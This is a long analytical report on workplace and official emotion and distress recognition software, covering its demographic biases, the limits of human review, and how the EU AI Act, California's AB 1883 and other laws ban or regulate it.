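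Accent has had less direct testing. *VIBE* (2026) found that language models that accept audio responded differently to speakers with different accents, most when giving advice and least when reviewing job candidates. The pattern held on a second set of recordings, where the models ranked similarly for bias. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) tested four models that process text, images, audio and video. Accuracy differed much more between ages, sexes and languages on audio tasks than on image and video tasks. Neither study asked the models to judge emotion, so the results are only a reason to test for such gaps before using a general-purpose model on a caller's voice.

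Some results are reassuring. In *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?* (2025), a speech emotion model worked about as well on Danish as on English, and for teenagers as for adults. But the participants were deliberately expressing four emotions, which probably makes their voices easier to classify than those of people at work.

Sex affects the voice through both anatomy and habit. *Deconstructing demographic bias in speech-based machine learning models for digital health* notes that some men speak at an unnaturally low pitch to fit a stereotype. One depression test relied mainly on energy and spectral measures for men and on pitch for women. *The Human Voice as a Digital Health Solution Leveraging Artificial Intelligence* reports that the test had an AUC of 0.9 for men and 0.8 for women. The AUC is the chance that the software scores a randomly chosen depressed person higher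 than a randomly chosen person who isn't depressed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The bias does not always run in the same direction, however. In the Apple study, 14% of men but 7% of women were above the 75% mark in the smaller set of recordings, which had 85 speakers, so a handful of people may account for the gap. *CO-VADA* (2025) cites earlier work in which speech emotion models did better on women. Ogunnubi, Li and Schuller (2026), in *Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition*, found signs of gender bias in two widely used speech models but did not establish how it would appear elsewhere. *A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection* (2026) reports lower error costs for men and similar costs across three age groups, but only six of its participants were women under 30. A vendor therefore can't apply one standard correction for sex and has to test each product.

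Relying on words doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Cross-Demographic Portability of Deep NLP-Based Depression Models* (2024) tested a model that used only what people said. Its sensitivity varied little, from 76% for women and 74% for men in the general population to 71% and 70% in a group of older people. But *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) found more errors on men's posts than on women's, and *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models reproduced human gender biases when inferring emotions from captions of scenes.

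Developers can reduce some of these errors. In *Domain Adversarial Training for Mitigating Gender Bias in Speech-based Mental Health Detection*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the E-DAIC interviews using a method that accounted for differences between the sexes, and its F1 score rose by up to 13.29 percentage points. A higher overall score does not by itself show that the gap between men and women closed, so a buyer would still want to see error rates for each sex.

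The insurance study reports a sensitivity and specificity of 72% for every age, sex and social disadvantage group in its final test. Identical figures in a dozen groups, one of them with only 51 people, are hard to believe, and the table may just repeat the overall result. Agreement with the questionnaire did vary. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it was 0.61 for callers from the least socially vulnerable areas and 0.44 for those from the most vulnerable. The most vulnerable group was small, so this gap could be partly chance.

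Autistic people often express emotions differently. Keating, Sowden‐Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatching Expressions*, used motion capture to record 25 autistic and 26 non-autistic adults posing anger, happiness and sadness. The autistic participants relied more on the mouth and less on the eyebrows to show anger, and their smiles were less exaggerated and didn't reach the eyes. Software trained on other people's faces might miss their anger and underrate their happiness, though the study didn't test any software and the expressions were posed. Voice software may also misread autistic people, since *Vocal smile is recognized but not embodied in autistic adults* notes that clinicians and researchers often describe autistic speech as monotonous or exaggerated. A detector that treats a flat voice as a sign of depression could repeatedly flag an autistic worker who is content.

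Emotion recognition software can perform poorly on people with facial paralysis. *Towards Facial Gesture Recognition in Photographs of Patients with Facial Palsy* describes a study by Xu and colleagues that used photographs of 45 patients showing six emotions. Software that had not been trained on such faces identified the correct emotion 23.89% of the time, not much better than guessing one emotion in six. Training on patients' faces raised accuracy to 66.58%, and to 61.67% for those with severe paralysis. Developers can therefore partly fix the problem, but only if they include people with facial paralysis in the training data.

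The effect of medication is harder to judge because developers often haven't studied it. The study of the depression test that worked better for men did not examine how psychiatric drugs affected participants' voices. Some antipsychotics stiffen the face and slow speech, so a detector could score these side effects as signs of illness, or rate a patient as worse just when treatment is working.

Trauma can cause the opposite error. Some people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) feel numb or detached and show little emotion, so a detector that relies on signs of agitation could score them as calm. Researchers could use E-DAIC's PTSD labels to check how often a detector misses people with flat faces and voices. For a police force that uses scores to decide which victims need support, missing these people would be the most dangerous mistake.

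### Why human review may not catch the errors

Vendors usually answer such concerns by saying that a person makes the final decision, and the law often requires some human oversight. How much this helps depends on whether the reviewer can spot the software's mistakes.

Suppose a reviewer interviews all 2,120 flagged workers and judges distress with 80% accuracy, independently of the software. The reviewer confirms 128 of the 160 correct flags and 392 of the 1,960 false ones. This raises the share of flags that are correct from 7.5% to about 25%, but about three quarters of the workers whom both the software and the reviewer call distressed are not distressed.

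The reviewer may also defer to the software, a tendency called automation bias. Glickman and Sharot (2024) measured it on a similar task in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Participants saw 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. They then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. When the AI disagreed, they switched in about 33% of trials, compared with about 4% when they could change their answer without seeing anyone else's.

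If the reviewer in the example deferred as often, they would confirm about 905 false flags and 138 correct ones, so only 13% of confirmed flags would be right.

The experiment also found that participants' own judgments gradually moved toward the AI's. The researchers had trained the AI on people's slightly biased answers, and it had exaggerated the bias, calling 65% of the groups of faces sad when half of them were. Before working with it, participants called about 50% of the groups sad. In their last round with it, they called 61% sad before seeing the AI's answer for that group. This did not happen when participants saw other people's answers instead. A supervisor who looks at distress scores all day might therefore learn to see distress where the software does. But participants who worked with an accurate AI got better at the task, so the effect depends on the software's accuracy. Judging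 faces in half a second with nothing at stake is also very different from interviewing a colleague.

Automation bias is not universal. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of it and four without. The bias was weaker or absent when experts did tasks similar to their own work, and many of the studies that found it used online workers who had little reason to be careful. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), about 1,600 members of the American public made an identification, received AI advice and could then change their answer. They followed wrong advice in 9% of trials. Cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did so less often. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. In distress detection, rejecting correct advice can mean dismissing a flag for a worker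 who is in distress.

Workload may matter as much as attitude. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes if doing so took extra effort. A manager who has to clear 40 flags before lunch, and fill in a form for each one they overrule, has an incentive to agree with the system. Fear of blame may also encourage agreement, since a manager who dismisses a flag will have to explain why if the worker then collapses, while few people will question a manager who took a false flag seriously.

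Scores can also mislead reviewers about base rates. von Felten and colleagues had 46 people use an AI to help diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, flu or dengue fever. Working with a version trained on data with too many dengue cases made people worse at judging when to trust the AI and reinforced their tendency to ignore how rare dengue is. Distress detectors often learn from datasets in which nearly half the people are depressed, so a reviewer in an ordinary workplace could make the same mistake. The study was small, but an employer could reduce the risk at little expense by printing the expected share of correct flags next to each flag.

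Even a careful reviewer with plenty of time has little to check the score against. They can find out whether the recording was noisy, the software scored the wrong speaker, the transcript is garbled or the worker had a cold, and they can look at what happened on the shift. These checks may reveal that a flag has a bad basis, but they can't confirm that the worker was distressed.

Watching the recording again isn't an independent check either, because the reviewer may misread the same face. *Facial Emotion Recognition in Patients with Post-Paralytic Facial Synkinesis* notes that people attribute negative emotions to patients with facial paralysis even when the patients are smiling. *There is just too much going on there* cites research in which facial expressions were more closely linked to negative interview ratings for autistic job candidates than for other candidates. If the software and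 the reviewer share a bias, their agreement will look like confirmation.

A better procedure would have the reviewer talk to the worker and write down a judgement before seeing the score. The company could then see how often the judgement and the score disagree, and identify reviewers who never overrule the software. This costs more, and a company willing to pay for the conversation may not need the score.

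### Disputing a score about your own feelings

A worker who disputes a distress score can't have a second sample tested, as an athlete who fails a drug test can. The best evidence is her own account, but an employer who trusted such accounts would have had less reason to buy the software. If she says she was fine, the employer can conclude that she is hiding her distress or is unaware of it, and her frustration at this may raise her next score.

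People may also doubt themselves instead of the score. In *Dice in the Black Box* (Springer, Hollis and Whittaker, 2018), 12 participants wrote about emotional events while a "mood meter" supposedly assessed how positive their words were. The meter moved at random, but their median rating of it was still "slightly accurate". Several tested it by typing happy words, and some made excuses for its mistakes, such as "I did not give it enough to work with". Three wrote as if it could detect the real feelings behind their words. The study is too small to show how common this is, but a worker's agreement with a score is weak evidence that the score is right.

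Other people do notice when a reading doesn't match how they feel. In *Emotionally Aware Moderation* (2025), participants received an emotion analysis of their own messages. Although 58.3% liked the idea, many said the analysis didn't fit how they felt. *The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025) looked at smartwatch users whose data contradicted their feelings. They tended to trust themselves when they were sure how they felt, but readings that were worse than they expected sometimes worried them, and a few felt dismissed when the watch rated their bad mood more positively. Someone who stops trusting a watch can take it off, but a call-centre agent usually can't switch off the monitoring.

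The insurance calls provide the strongest evidence against always believing the person. In 42 recordings, the software's estimate and the member's questionnaire answers were at least two severity categories apart. Therapists who listened to the calls without seeing either result agreed with the software twice as often as with the questionnaire. Some members may well have played down or exaggerated their symptoms when an insurer's employee asked about them. But the therapists relied on much the same words and voice as the software, so they could share its mistakes. The 42 calls were also selected for extreme disagreement, so they are weak evidence about ordinary calls. A large gap between a score and a person's account doesn't show which one is wrong, but it is a reason for a clinician to talk to the person.

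A voice model's measured accuracy can depend on which questionnaire defines depression. *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument* tested one model on the same recordings of pregnant women against two questionnaires. The AUC was 0.645 against a depression questionnaire designed for use around childbirth, and 0.510, about the same as guessing, against the PHQ-8. The PHQ-8 asks about symptoms such as tiredness, which pregnancy itself can cause. A pregnant worker who wanted to dispute a score would first need to know which questionnaire the software's definition of "depressed" came from, and companies seldom tell workers this.

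A fair appeal process could still catch some errors. The employer could give the worker the recording, the score, the cutoff and the error rates for people like her, and let her point out a bad phone line or a sore throat. She could also ask for a decision based on something checkable. To take her off the phones, her manager would then have to show that she had mishandled calls, and she could use recordings of those calls to respond.

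### When a score meant to help becomes a score used to punish

The insurance study also reused old recordings. Members had agreed to let the insurer record their calls for "quality and training purposes", and researchers later used calls from as early as January 2019 to test software that estimates depression. The research followed the rules. An ethics board classed it as a quality improvement project, the insurer's data committee approved it, and the researchers removed identifying details. There is no sign that anybody's care or insurance suffered. But a person who agreed to be recorded in 2019 could hardly have expected this use, and any organisation with an archive of old calls could easily do the same with fewer safeguards.

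Distress scores collected to support workers can end up being used for discipline even if no one starts with bad intentions. For example, an emergency service might score its dispatchers' voices so that it can offer a break after a terrible call. One dispatcher gets several flags, and her supervisor tries to help by giving her fewer difficult calls. At her next review, she misses a promotion because she has handled fewer difficult calls than her colleagues. A year later a caller dies after she makes a mistake, and lawyers ask for every record that bears on her fitness for work. The service now has to explain why it left someone with a history of distress flags on the phones. The next time a dispatcher gets several flags, the service takes her off duty to protect itself.

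Each person in this example has a defensible reason for using the score, and the more seriously an employer takes its duty to protect staff, the harder a flag is to ignore. Promises about how scores will be used help only if they limit what the employer can do. A service that deletes scores within a day, sends them only to the dispatcher or leaves them with an outside counsellor would have no scores to give a manager or a lawyer. Group-level reports protect workers less in small teams, since a report on three people hides very little about each of them.

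Changing the purpose also makes the cutoff wrong. Suppose the company with 10,000 workers chose the low cutoff in the table because it only wanted to offer counselling. It accepted that 96% of the flags would be false, since workers who don't need counselling can ignore the email. If a manager later uses the same list to choose whom to make redundant, 4,750 of the 4,940 people on it will have been falsely flagged.

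## What does the law forbid, allow and leave open?

In the European Union, an employer that scores its workers' voices for distress even once will usually break the law, whether it wants to help them or discipline them. The EU's AI Act bans most emotion recognition at work and in education. In other settings, the Act allows the technology under conditions, most of which do not apply until December 2027. In the United States, legality depends on the state, the employer and what the software is claimed to detect.

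### The European ban

Article 3(39) of the AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system that uses people's biometric data for the purpose of "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions of natural persons". Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) has banned selling or using an AI system "to infer emotions of a natural person" in a workplace or educational institution, unless the system is there for medical or safety reasons. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

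The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the EU's executive interprets these words. National authorities will probably follow the guidelines, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The Commission reads "workplace" broadly enough to include shops, cars and video calls. In its view, the ban protects contractors, trainees, volunteers, people on probation and job applicants as well as employees. Article 5(1)(f) does not mention applicants, but the Commission reasons that the imbalance of power between employer and worker already exists during recruitment. On this reading, a European employer cannot use Imentiv AI's software to detect applicants' emotions from their faces and voices.

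Software that tracks the emotional tone of video meetings is also illegal, even if the employer only wants to prevent conflict. MorphCast therefore can't sell its meeting software to European offices. The company's move to California doesn't change this, because the Act also applies to foreign providers if people use their systems' output in the EU.

Lawmakers gave two kinds of reason in the Act's preamble. The first is scientific. People express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and the systems lack specificity and have limited reliability and generalisability. Specificity, reliability and generalisability are three of the four tests that Barrett and colleagues set in their 2019 review of facial expressions, and a footnote in the Commission's guidelines cites an article about that review. The second is that workers and students are in a weak position to refuse, which would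 be true even if the software worked perfectly.

### The medical and safety exception

The European Commission limits therapeutic uses under the medical exception to approved medical devices and excludes general monitoring of stress, motivation and job satisfaction. Using a system to look for burnout or depression among staff therefore remains illegal. A system that helps an autistic employee understand colleagues' emotions is allowed because it assists the worker instead of assessing them.

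The safety exception covers threats to life and health, but not theft or fraud. An employer may measure anxiety in someone who works with dangerous machines or chemicals if high anxiety would create a specific danger. The employer must have an explicit need, consult workers or their representatives, and check that no less intrusive method would work. It must not use the data to judge the worker's performance.

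An emergency dispatcher is a harder case, because a caller could die if the dispatcher is too distressed to think clearly. But the service could give every dispatcher a break after a terrible call without scoring anyone's voice, and having that option would weaken its case for a detector. The case for applying the exception to Cisco's burnout score for call-centre agents is even weaker, because an exhausted agent at a bank endangers nobody.

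The Commission also allows a call centre to use emotion recognition for an agent's personal training, provided that human resources staff never see the results and the results cannot affect the agent's job. The Act contains no exception for training, so a court might reject the Commission's. MetLife's old system would not qualify anyway, because supervisors could review a count of each agent's alerts.

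The Act lets national governments adopt rules that protect workers better than it does, and the Commission gives the example of a country that forbids emotion recognition at work even for medical purposes.

### Is distress an emotion or a physical state?

The preamble excludes "physical states, such as pain or fatigue" from emotions, so an alarm for drowsy pilots is not emotion recognition. It also excludes the mere detection of an obvious expression or gesture. A broadcaster may count how often its newsreaders smile, but software that infers happiness from the smiles is recognising emotion.

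MetLife's on-screen prompts show how small the difference between a lawful and an unlawful prompt can be. The speedometer for talking too fast would probably be lawful, because it reported something anybody could hear. The heart for too little empathy is probably unlawful, because the Commission warns that companies cannot escape the ban by relabelling an emotion as an attitude. The coffee cup's status depends on whether it means that the agent sounds tired, which is a physical state, or bored, which the Commission treats as covered by the ban.

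Distress appears on neither list. The preamble's examples of emotions include sadness, anger, embarrassment and shame, and the Commission wants authorities to interpret "emotion" broadly. Distress in the clinical sense and a victim's fear therefore almost certainly count as emotions.

The law's treatment of stress monitoring is less certain, because stress is partly a bodily response. A seller could argue that a badge or chair that measures physical strain is closer to a fatigue alarm than to a mood detector. In its guidelines, the Commission discusses stress monitoring only to explain why the medical and safety exception does not cover it. It therefore assumes, without arguing for it, that measuring stress counts as inferring an emotion. A court might distinguish between them, in which case Framery's experimental office chair could lawfully record a worker's heart rate but not infer from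 it that the worker is nervous.

The legal line between physical and emotional states also matches the evidence fairly well, since fatigue alarms have much better support than mood detectors.

### Text, customers and intentions

The ban applies only to systems that use biometric data. The European Commission notes that the AI Act defines such data more widely than the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, because the data need not be able to identify anyone. The definition covers voices, faces, typing rhythm, gait, heartbeat and brain waves. It does not cover the meaning of written words, so the ban does not apply to software that infers emotion from the meaning of a text.

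This is a large gap, because SIGMA, the depression system, did almost as well with words alone as with words, voice and face. An employer that ran the full version on its staff would break the ban, but one that ran the words-only version on their emails probably would not. The law is less clear on transcripts of phone calls, because the software starts from a recorded voice, while the Commission's example of lawful text analysis concerns the tone of a written article. Data protection law still applies to all of these uses, and the Act separately treats systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk.

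Customers are also outside the ban. A call centre may detect a caller's anger, for example to help agents cope with it, and a bank may use cameras to look for customers who seem about to commit a robbery. But agents speak on the same calls as customers, and Wolters Kluwer warns that the line between monitoring customers and monitoring workers can blur. The Commission accepts that some systems will unavoidably pick up workers' emotions, and considers them lawful if assessing workers is not their main purpose. The company must still take precautions and make sure that no employee suffers as a result.

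Those precautions work only if the software correctly identifies who is speaking. SIGMA labels whoever talks most as the participant, which on a customer-service call could easily be the agent. To stay within the law, a company would do better to record the two sides separately and delete the agent's side before the analysis.

The Act is inconsistent about intentions. The definition in Article 3(39) covers emotions and intentions, but the ban mentions only emotions. If a warehouse used cameras to predict which workers were about to steal, the ban, read literally, would not apply, because the software predicts an intention. The Commission reads the ban as including intentions for the sake of consistency. On that reading the warehouse would have no exception to rely on, because preventing theft is not a safety reason. But a court may treat the difference in wording as deliberate, especially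 when a mistake could cost a company millions. In practice, much of this software works by detecting signs of nervousness, and the ban would cover that step.

### Police, borders and other high-risk uses

The Act classes the emotion recognition it does not ban as "high-risk", which means that these systems are legal but must meet a set of requirements. The provider must manage risks, use suitable training and test data, keep technical records, design the system so that people can oversee it, and state its accuracy in the instructions. The stated accuracy would give buyers better information than a claim on a website, but the Act sets no minimum accuracy for distress detectors, and accuracy measured in a clinic would be weak evidence of accuracy in an airport.

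The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of high-risk systems, including police body cameras that flag an "aggressive posture", a system that watches a concert audience for rising aggression, and call-centre software that detects customers' anger. Another example is a smartwatch that tells its wearer how they feel, even if nobody else sees the result.

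Under the draft guidelines, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk rules simply by requiring a person to be involved, even if that person makes the final decision, as with iBorderCtrl. The provider can seek an exemption if the system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people. Scoring an identifiable person's distress would usually count as profiling.

The Act has separate entries for several uses that this technology's developers have proposed: polygraphs "and similar tools" for the police, the same tools for migration authorities, systems that evaluate the reliability of evidence, systems that help officials examine asylum applications, and systems that classify emergency calls. A European version of TRIDENT, the proposed emergency-call system, would therefore be high-risk on two grounds. A new iBorderCtrl would also be high-risk, but not banned.

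These entries apply only where other EU or national law already allows the use of such tools, so a country that forbids lie detectors in police interviews can go on forbidding them. The rules of evidence separately determine whether a court may hear about a score. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a company that sells voice analysis to intelligence agencies can stay outside its rules.

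Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition have had to tell the people exposed to it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that this applies to recordings as well as live analysis, and that the notice must come no later than the first exposure. The organisation must disclose that the system is operating, but the Act does not require it to explain why. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives the same advice and adds that data protection law may still require the organisation to give its reasons. Giving notice does not make an illegal system legal, so employers remain bound by the ban.

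The duty has an exception for the police. The text of Article 50, reproduced in the European Union's *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, exempts emotion recognition that is "permitted by law to detect, prevent or investigate criminal offences", subject to safeguards. The Act's other transparency duties have exceptions for crime only where a law expressly authorises the secret use. For emotion recognition, the European Commission considers general rules on police powers sufficient if they permit the use. A suspect may therefore never learn that software assessed their emotions during an interview.

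An asylum applicant should be in a better position, because an asylum interview is not normally a criminal investigation. The exemption depends on why the software is used, so officials would have to tell the applicant about it unless they were using it to investigate a crime, such as people smuggling. But applicants who are told may still feel unable to object, and knowing that their fear is being measured could make the interview more frightening.

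The Act requires providers to register high-risk systems in an EU database, but the public cannot see the section for police, migration and border systems. Journalists and researchers may need to sue, as Patrick Breyer did over iBorderCtrl, to find out what authorities have bought.

### The delay to December 2027

Most of the high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. Less than a week before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. For emotion recognition and the other uses described above, they now start on 2 December 2027. The omnibus did not change the ban on emotion recognition at work, and it kept the duty to tell people about the systems.

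Some systems will have much longer to comply. If a provider puts a system on the market before December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling new copies of the same model. A customer-anger detector that first went on sale in November 2027 could in theory stay outside the rules as long as nobody redesigned it. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, so a police force could use an emotion-scoring program for several years before the program had to meet the Act's standards.

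According to the regulation, the rules were delayed because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready, and companies would have faced higher costs to comply with rules that nobody had fully explained. The preparations were indeed incomplete. The European Commission published its draft high-risk guidelines on 19 May 2026, and they were still a draft on 3 September, when the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) commented on them. But the Act had required the Commission to produce those guidelines by February 2026, so the Commission's own lateness contributed to the delay.

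European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil-society groups, opposed the changes and joined more than a hundred other organisations in calling the Commission's wider package of digital reforms the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. EDRi had also objected to the original compromise, which banned employers from using emotion recognition but still let police and border authorities use it. The delay increases that difference, because an employer already risks a large fine for scoring workers' voices, while a border agency that scores travellers' voices does not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements.

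The argument for waiting for standards is weaker for distress detection than for some other kinds of AI. A standards body can describe how to test whether software reads a passport correctly. To do the same for distress, it would have to choose a ground truth, and psychologists have not agreed on one. More time may produce a standard for testing paperwork and data quality without settling whether the scores measure distress.

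The omnibus could help by letting more organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health information, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must protect the data and delete it afterwards. A call centre could, for example, check whether its software rates the voices of Black or autistic customers as angrier. The new article does not require these checks, though the high-risk rules will require providers to look for bias.

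### The Budapest Bank case

Data protection law can stop emotion recognition independently of the AI Act. The best-known European penalty is the 250 million forint fine (then roughly €700,000) that Hungary's data protection authority, the NAIH, imposed on Budapest Bank in a decision published in 2022.

The bank recorded its customer service calls, and software analysed them for keywords, pauses and signs of emotion, such as changes in the speed, volume and pitch of the voice. The software ranked the calls so that staff could decide which dissatisfied customers to phone back first. The bank wanted to prevent complaints, keep customers and check the quality of its agents' work.

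The bank told customers that it was recording the call, but not that software would analyse their emotions. It relied on its "legitimate interests", a ground in the GDPR that lets an organisation process personal data without consent if its interests outweigh those of the people concerned. Its own assessment had found that the analysis posed a high risk. The bank admitted that it had not properly informed customers or given them a chance to object, because it had concluded that it could not.

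The authority found that the bank had not properly weighed its interests against its customers' rights. It considered that only freely given and informed consent could justify analysing emotions in this way. It ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions and to bring the rest of its call analysis into line with the law.

The case did not depend on whether the software was accurate, so the authority did not have to establish what thousands of callers had felt. The decision is therefore not evidence that the software failed, and a company with real consent could still use an equally doubtful system on its customers.

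Today, the AI Act would allow the bank to analyse customers' emotions if it told them, and the bank would also have to meet the high-risk requirements once they apply. Using the analysis to judge its agents' emotions would be illegal even if they agreed, because Article 5(1)(f) has no exception for consent.

### California's new law

California's AB 1883 became law on 30 September 2026 and adds sections 1580 to 1583 to the state's Labor Code. It specifies no start date, so it takes effect on 1 January 2027, like other ordinary California statutes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had analysed an earlier version of the bill.

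Employers may not use an AI surveillance tool on employees to recognise, infer or predict "an individual's emotional state", or to collect data from their nervous systems. Earlier versions would also have restricted facial recognition and the inference of religion, disability and other personal characteristics. Lawmakers dropped these parts, leaving a short law mainly about emotion recognition.

The law is wider than the European ban in that it covers tools that collect employees' communications and behaviour, whether or not these count as biometric data. It should therefore apply to a program that infers burnout from emails. But it is narrower in that it protects employees, and its definition of "employee" does not mention applicants, so it may not cover an employer that analyses faces in job interviews.

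The safety clause, which preserves an employer's right to use a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban, is ambiguous. It could exempt any tool used for safety, even one that infers emotions, or it could merely confirm that employers may keep using safety tools that do not infer emotions. Under the first reading, an emergency service could monitor its dispatchers' distress by describing this as a safety measure. California's law has no tests like the Commission's tests of necessity and proportionality to limit that argument.

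The bill's history is inconclusive. An earlier version exempted tools to the extent that they ensured safety. Lawmakers removed that wording from the list of exemptions, which suggests that they wanted something narrower, but the final law still mentions safety. A court could also avoid the question by concluding that a fatigue alarm never infers an "emotional state." The law does not define that phrase and, unlike the AI Act, does not exclude physical states.

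An employer may have to pay a penalty of up to $500 for each violation, but the law does not define what counts as one violation. Suppose a company scores the voices of 200 call-centre agents. If each agent counts as one violation, the maximum penalty is $100,000, which a large employer might accept as a cost of doing business. If every scored call counts and each agent takes 50 calls a day, the maximum is $5 million a day.

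The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, and a court can award punitive damages and order an employer to stop violating it. An earlier version expressly let employees bring their own lawsuits. The final law removes that provision but still refers to an employee recovering a penalty, so lawyers are likely to disagree about whether employees can sue on their own.

Unlike many American workplace laws, this one covers public employers, including cities and the University of California. It exempts the development of aircraft and of products for defence, space and national security, but only where an employer reasonably needs the tool to comply with a federal law or regulation or a binding federal contract. A defence manufacturer could not, for example, use the exemption to monitor the mood of its canteen staff.

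### Older American laws

The federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most private employers in the United States to use lie detectors, which it defines to include voice stress analysers, on employees or job applicants. Congress passed it after seeing employers dismiss or reject people because of machines that could not reliably identify liars.

The law allows private employers to use polygraph tests in a few situations. For example, an employer investigating a theft that caused it a loss may ask a suspected employee to take one under strict conditions. These exceptions cover only the polygraph, which records breathing, blood pressure and sweating, so the employer cannot give the same employee a voice stress test. Government employers are exempt from the whole law, so police departments can use voice stress analysers on job applicants.

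The 1988 law's definition depends on whether somebody uses the machine to form an opinion about a person's honesty. A company that scores job applicants for truthfulness from their voices is probably breaking the law, whatever it calls the product, but one that uses the same measurements to score burnout probably isn't. The law therefore doesn't cover vendors' claims that a voice reveals distress.

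In Massachusetts, a job applicant named Brendan Baker sued the pharmacy chain CVS under an older state law on lie detectors. Baker alleged that CVS had required applicants to do HireVue interviews, which software then analysed for qualities including integrity. In 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss the claim. The case later settled, so no court decided whether the software counted as a lie detector under that law.

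Disability law may matter more for distress itself. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer may not give applicants a medical examination before offering them a job, and may examine existing employees only for reasons connected with the job. In 2005 a federal appeals court held that a personality test that could reveal mental illness was a medical examination, even though the employer had used it to choose people for promotion. A voice test that estimates depression looks similar. An employee's lawyer could more easily argue that it is a medical examination if the vendor advertises that its results agree with a clinical questionnaire. A vendor would have a better defence if it claimed only to measure "energy", but it would then have less evidence that its product is useful.

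Some US states have added rules about hiring. Illinois requires employers to tell applicants if AI will analyse their video interviews, explain how it works and get their consent. Maryland requires a signed waiver before an employer uses facial recognition in an interview. Both rules help applicants know what is happening, but someone who needs the job may feel they have to agree.

### Britain, South Korea and China

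Britain has no specific ban on emotion recognition at work. Its data protection law, which began as a copy of the GDPR, requires employers to have a lawful reason for monitoring and to use no more data than they need. An autistic worker repeatedly flagged by the software could also claim disability discrimination under the Equality Act. In October 2022 the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warned organisations against relying on emotion analysis. Its deputy commissioner, Stephen Bonner, said such technologies "may not work yet, or indeed ever". Despite the warning, each employer is left to judge its own system until the regulator investigates.

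South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also regulates AI by risk and does not ban emotion recognition. Its "high-impact" category includes AI that analyzes biometric information for criminal investigations and AI that makes important judgments about individuals, such as in hiring. Operators of these systems must manage risks, provide explanations and arrange for human supervision. These duties would probably apply to a police interview score or a hiring tool, but might not apply to a burnout dashboard that led to no decision.

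China's Personal Information Protection Law treats biometric information as sensitive. Organisations may process it only for a specific purpose and when strictly necessary, and if they rely on consent, they must ask for that consent separately. The facial recognition rules that took effect in June 2025 cover identifying people, not detecting their feelings. In contrast to the European ban, draft rules that Chinese regulators published in December 2025 would require companies whose chatbots imitate human personalities to assess users' emotions and intervene when these become extreme. Like workplace burnout tools, these assessments are meant to protect the people assessed, and they would raise the same measurement problem.

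The table sorts five uses of the technology by the rules in the EU and California. The entries for high-risk systems apply only if other laws allow the use.

| Use | Status under the EU's AI Act | Must the user tell people under the AI Act? | California's AB 1883, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnout dashboard that scores staff's voices | Banned since February 2025 | A notice would not make it legal | Banned, unless a court reads the safety clause widely |
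| Fatigue alarm for pilots | Allowed, because fatigue is a physical state | No, though data protection law still applies | Probably allowed |
| Detector for customers' anger | High-risk, with requirements from December 2027 | Yes, since August 2026 | Probably allowed if it ignores the agent |
| Score for a suspect in a police interview | High-risk, with requirements from December 2027, or by August 2030 for existing systems | No, if the law permits its use to investigate crime | Does not apply, because the suspect is not an employee |
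| Score for an applicant in an asylum interview | High-risk, with the same dates as the police score | Yes, unless officials are using it to investigate a crime | Does not apply |

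## Should some uses be banned even if the scores were accurate?

Suppose a call-centre agent's father is dying and she has told nobody at work. Software detects the strain in her voice and flags her to her manager as distressed. The score is accurate, so critics who object only to wrong scores would have no complaint, but others would call this the worst case because her employer now knows something it had no right to know.

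These objections support different policies. If the concern is that the software makes mistakes, a government can require tests and relax its rules as accuracy improves. But more accurate software strengthens the case for a ban if the objection is that employers and officials should not have this information.

| Policy | What it rests on | If the scores became accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on systems without proven scientific validity | Error | It would no longer apply to products that pass |
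| Minimum accuracy for each group of people | Error | Vendors would meet it more easily |
| Ban on scoring workers and pupils | Error and unequal power | Unequal power would still support it |
| Ban on using scores to discipline or prosecute | Error and unequal power | It would matter more, because scores would be harder to dispute |
| Ban on all emotion recognition | Error and human dignity | Dignity would still support it |

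Greater accuracy also weakens the objection about mistakes but strengthens the one about privacy. The agent could lose her job over a score no better than a coin toss, but that score would reveal nothing about her father.

Making a detector more accurate can also reduce privacy. *Emotional Entanglement* (2021), a study of the Chinese emotion recognition market by the British human rights group ARTICLE 19, describes a school in Hangzhou whose cameras marked pupils as inattentive for resting their heads on their desks. Some of those pupils might be ill, so the vice principal suggested that the school nurse draw up a list of sick children for the system to ignore. The correction would be sensible, but the software would then need the children's health information. Barrett's proposal to read faces together with a person's situation and history would reduce privacy in the same way.

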